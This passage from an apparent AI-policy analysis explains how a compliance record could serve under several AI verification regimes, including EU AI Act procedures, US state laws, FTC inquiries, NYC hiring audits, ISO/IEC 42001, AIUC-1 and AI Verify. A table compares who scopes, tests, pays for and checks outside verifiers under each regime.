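- For a notified body, it can serve as an index that shows where the evidence for each requirement is.
- Developers under the EU code or the two state laws can use one internally to track which promises in their safety framework they have kept. Publishing it as proof of compliance could be a misleading statement.
- In an FTC inquiry, a dated record could support a narrow claim, such as that certain components were installed on a certain day.
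- A New York City employer could use one to track which hiring tools have a current audit, but it can't replace the impact ratios.
- An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier may accept it as one sign that a company monitors its controls, and AIUC-1's testers could use it to decide what to attack.
- With AI Verify, it can show which process questions and tests a company has completed, but readers still need the results.

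The table compares the regimes with the main requirements for independent verification. It combines some of the nine and leaves out California's and Connecticut's schemes for verification organisations.

| Regime | Does an outsider set or check the scope? | Does an outsider test the system? | Who chooses and pays the outsider? | Who checks the outsider? | What is public? | Specific penalty for a false report? |
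|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, internal control | No | No | No outsider | No outsider, but authorities may inspect the provider | A register entry for most listed uses | Yes |
| EU, notified body | Yes | If the provider's tests aren't good enough | Usually the provider | National authorities | The CE mark with the body's number | Yes |
| EU code for general-purpose models | The AI Office can | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | The AI Office can | Summaries, where needed | Yes |
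| California and New York | No | Only if the developer wants it | The developer | Nobody | The framework and summaries of results | Yes |
| FTC inquiry | Yes | It can | The government | The courts | Complaints and settlements | Usually only after a first order |
| New York City hiring law | The employer decides whether the law applies | Yes, for bias only | The employer or vendor | The city, but rarely | A summary of the audit | Small fines for violations |
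| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier reviews the company's choice | No | The company | Accreditation bodies | Usually the certificate | No |
| AIUC-1 | Partly, through a fixed standard | Yes, every quarter | The company | The body behind the standard | Usually the certificate | No |
| AI Verify | No | Only if the company hires a tester | The company | Nobody | Whatever the company publishes | No |
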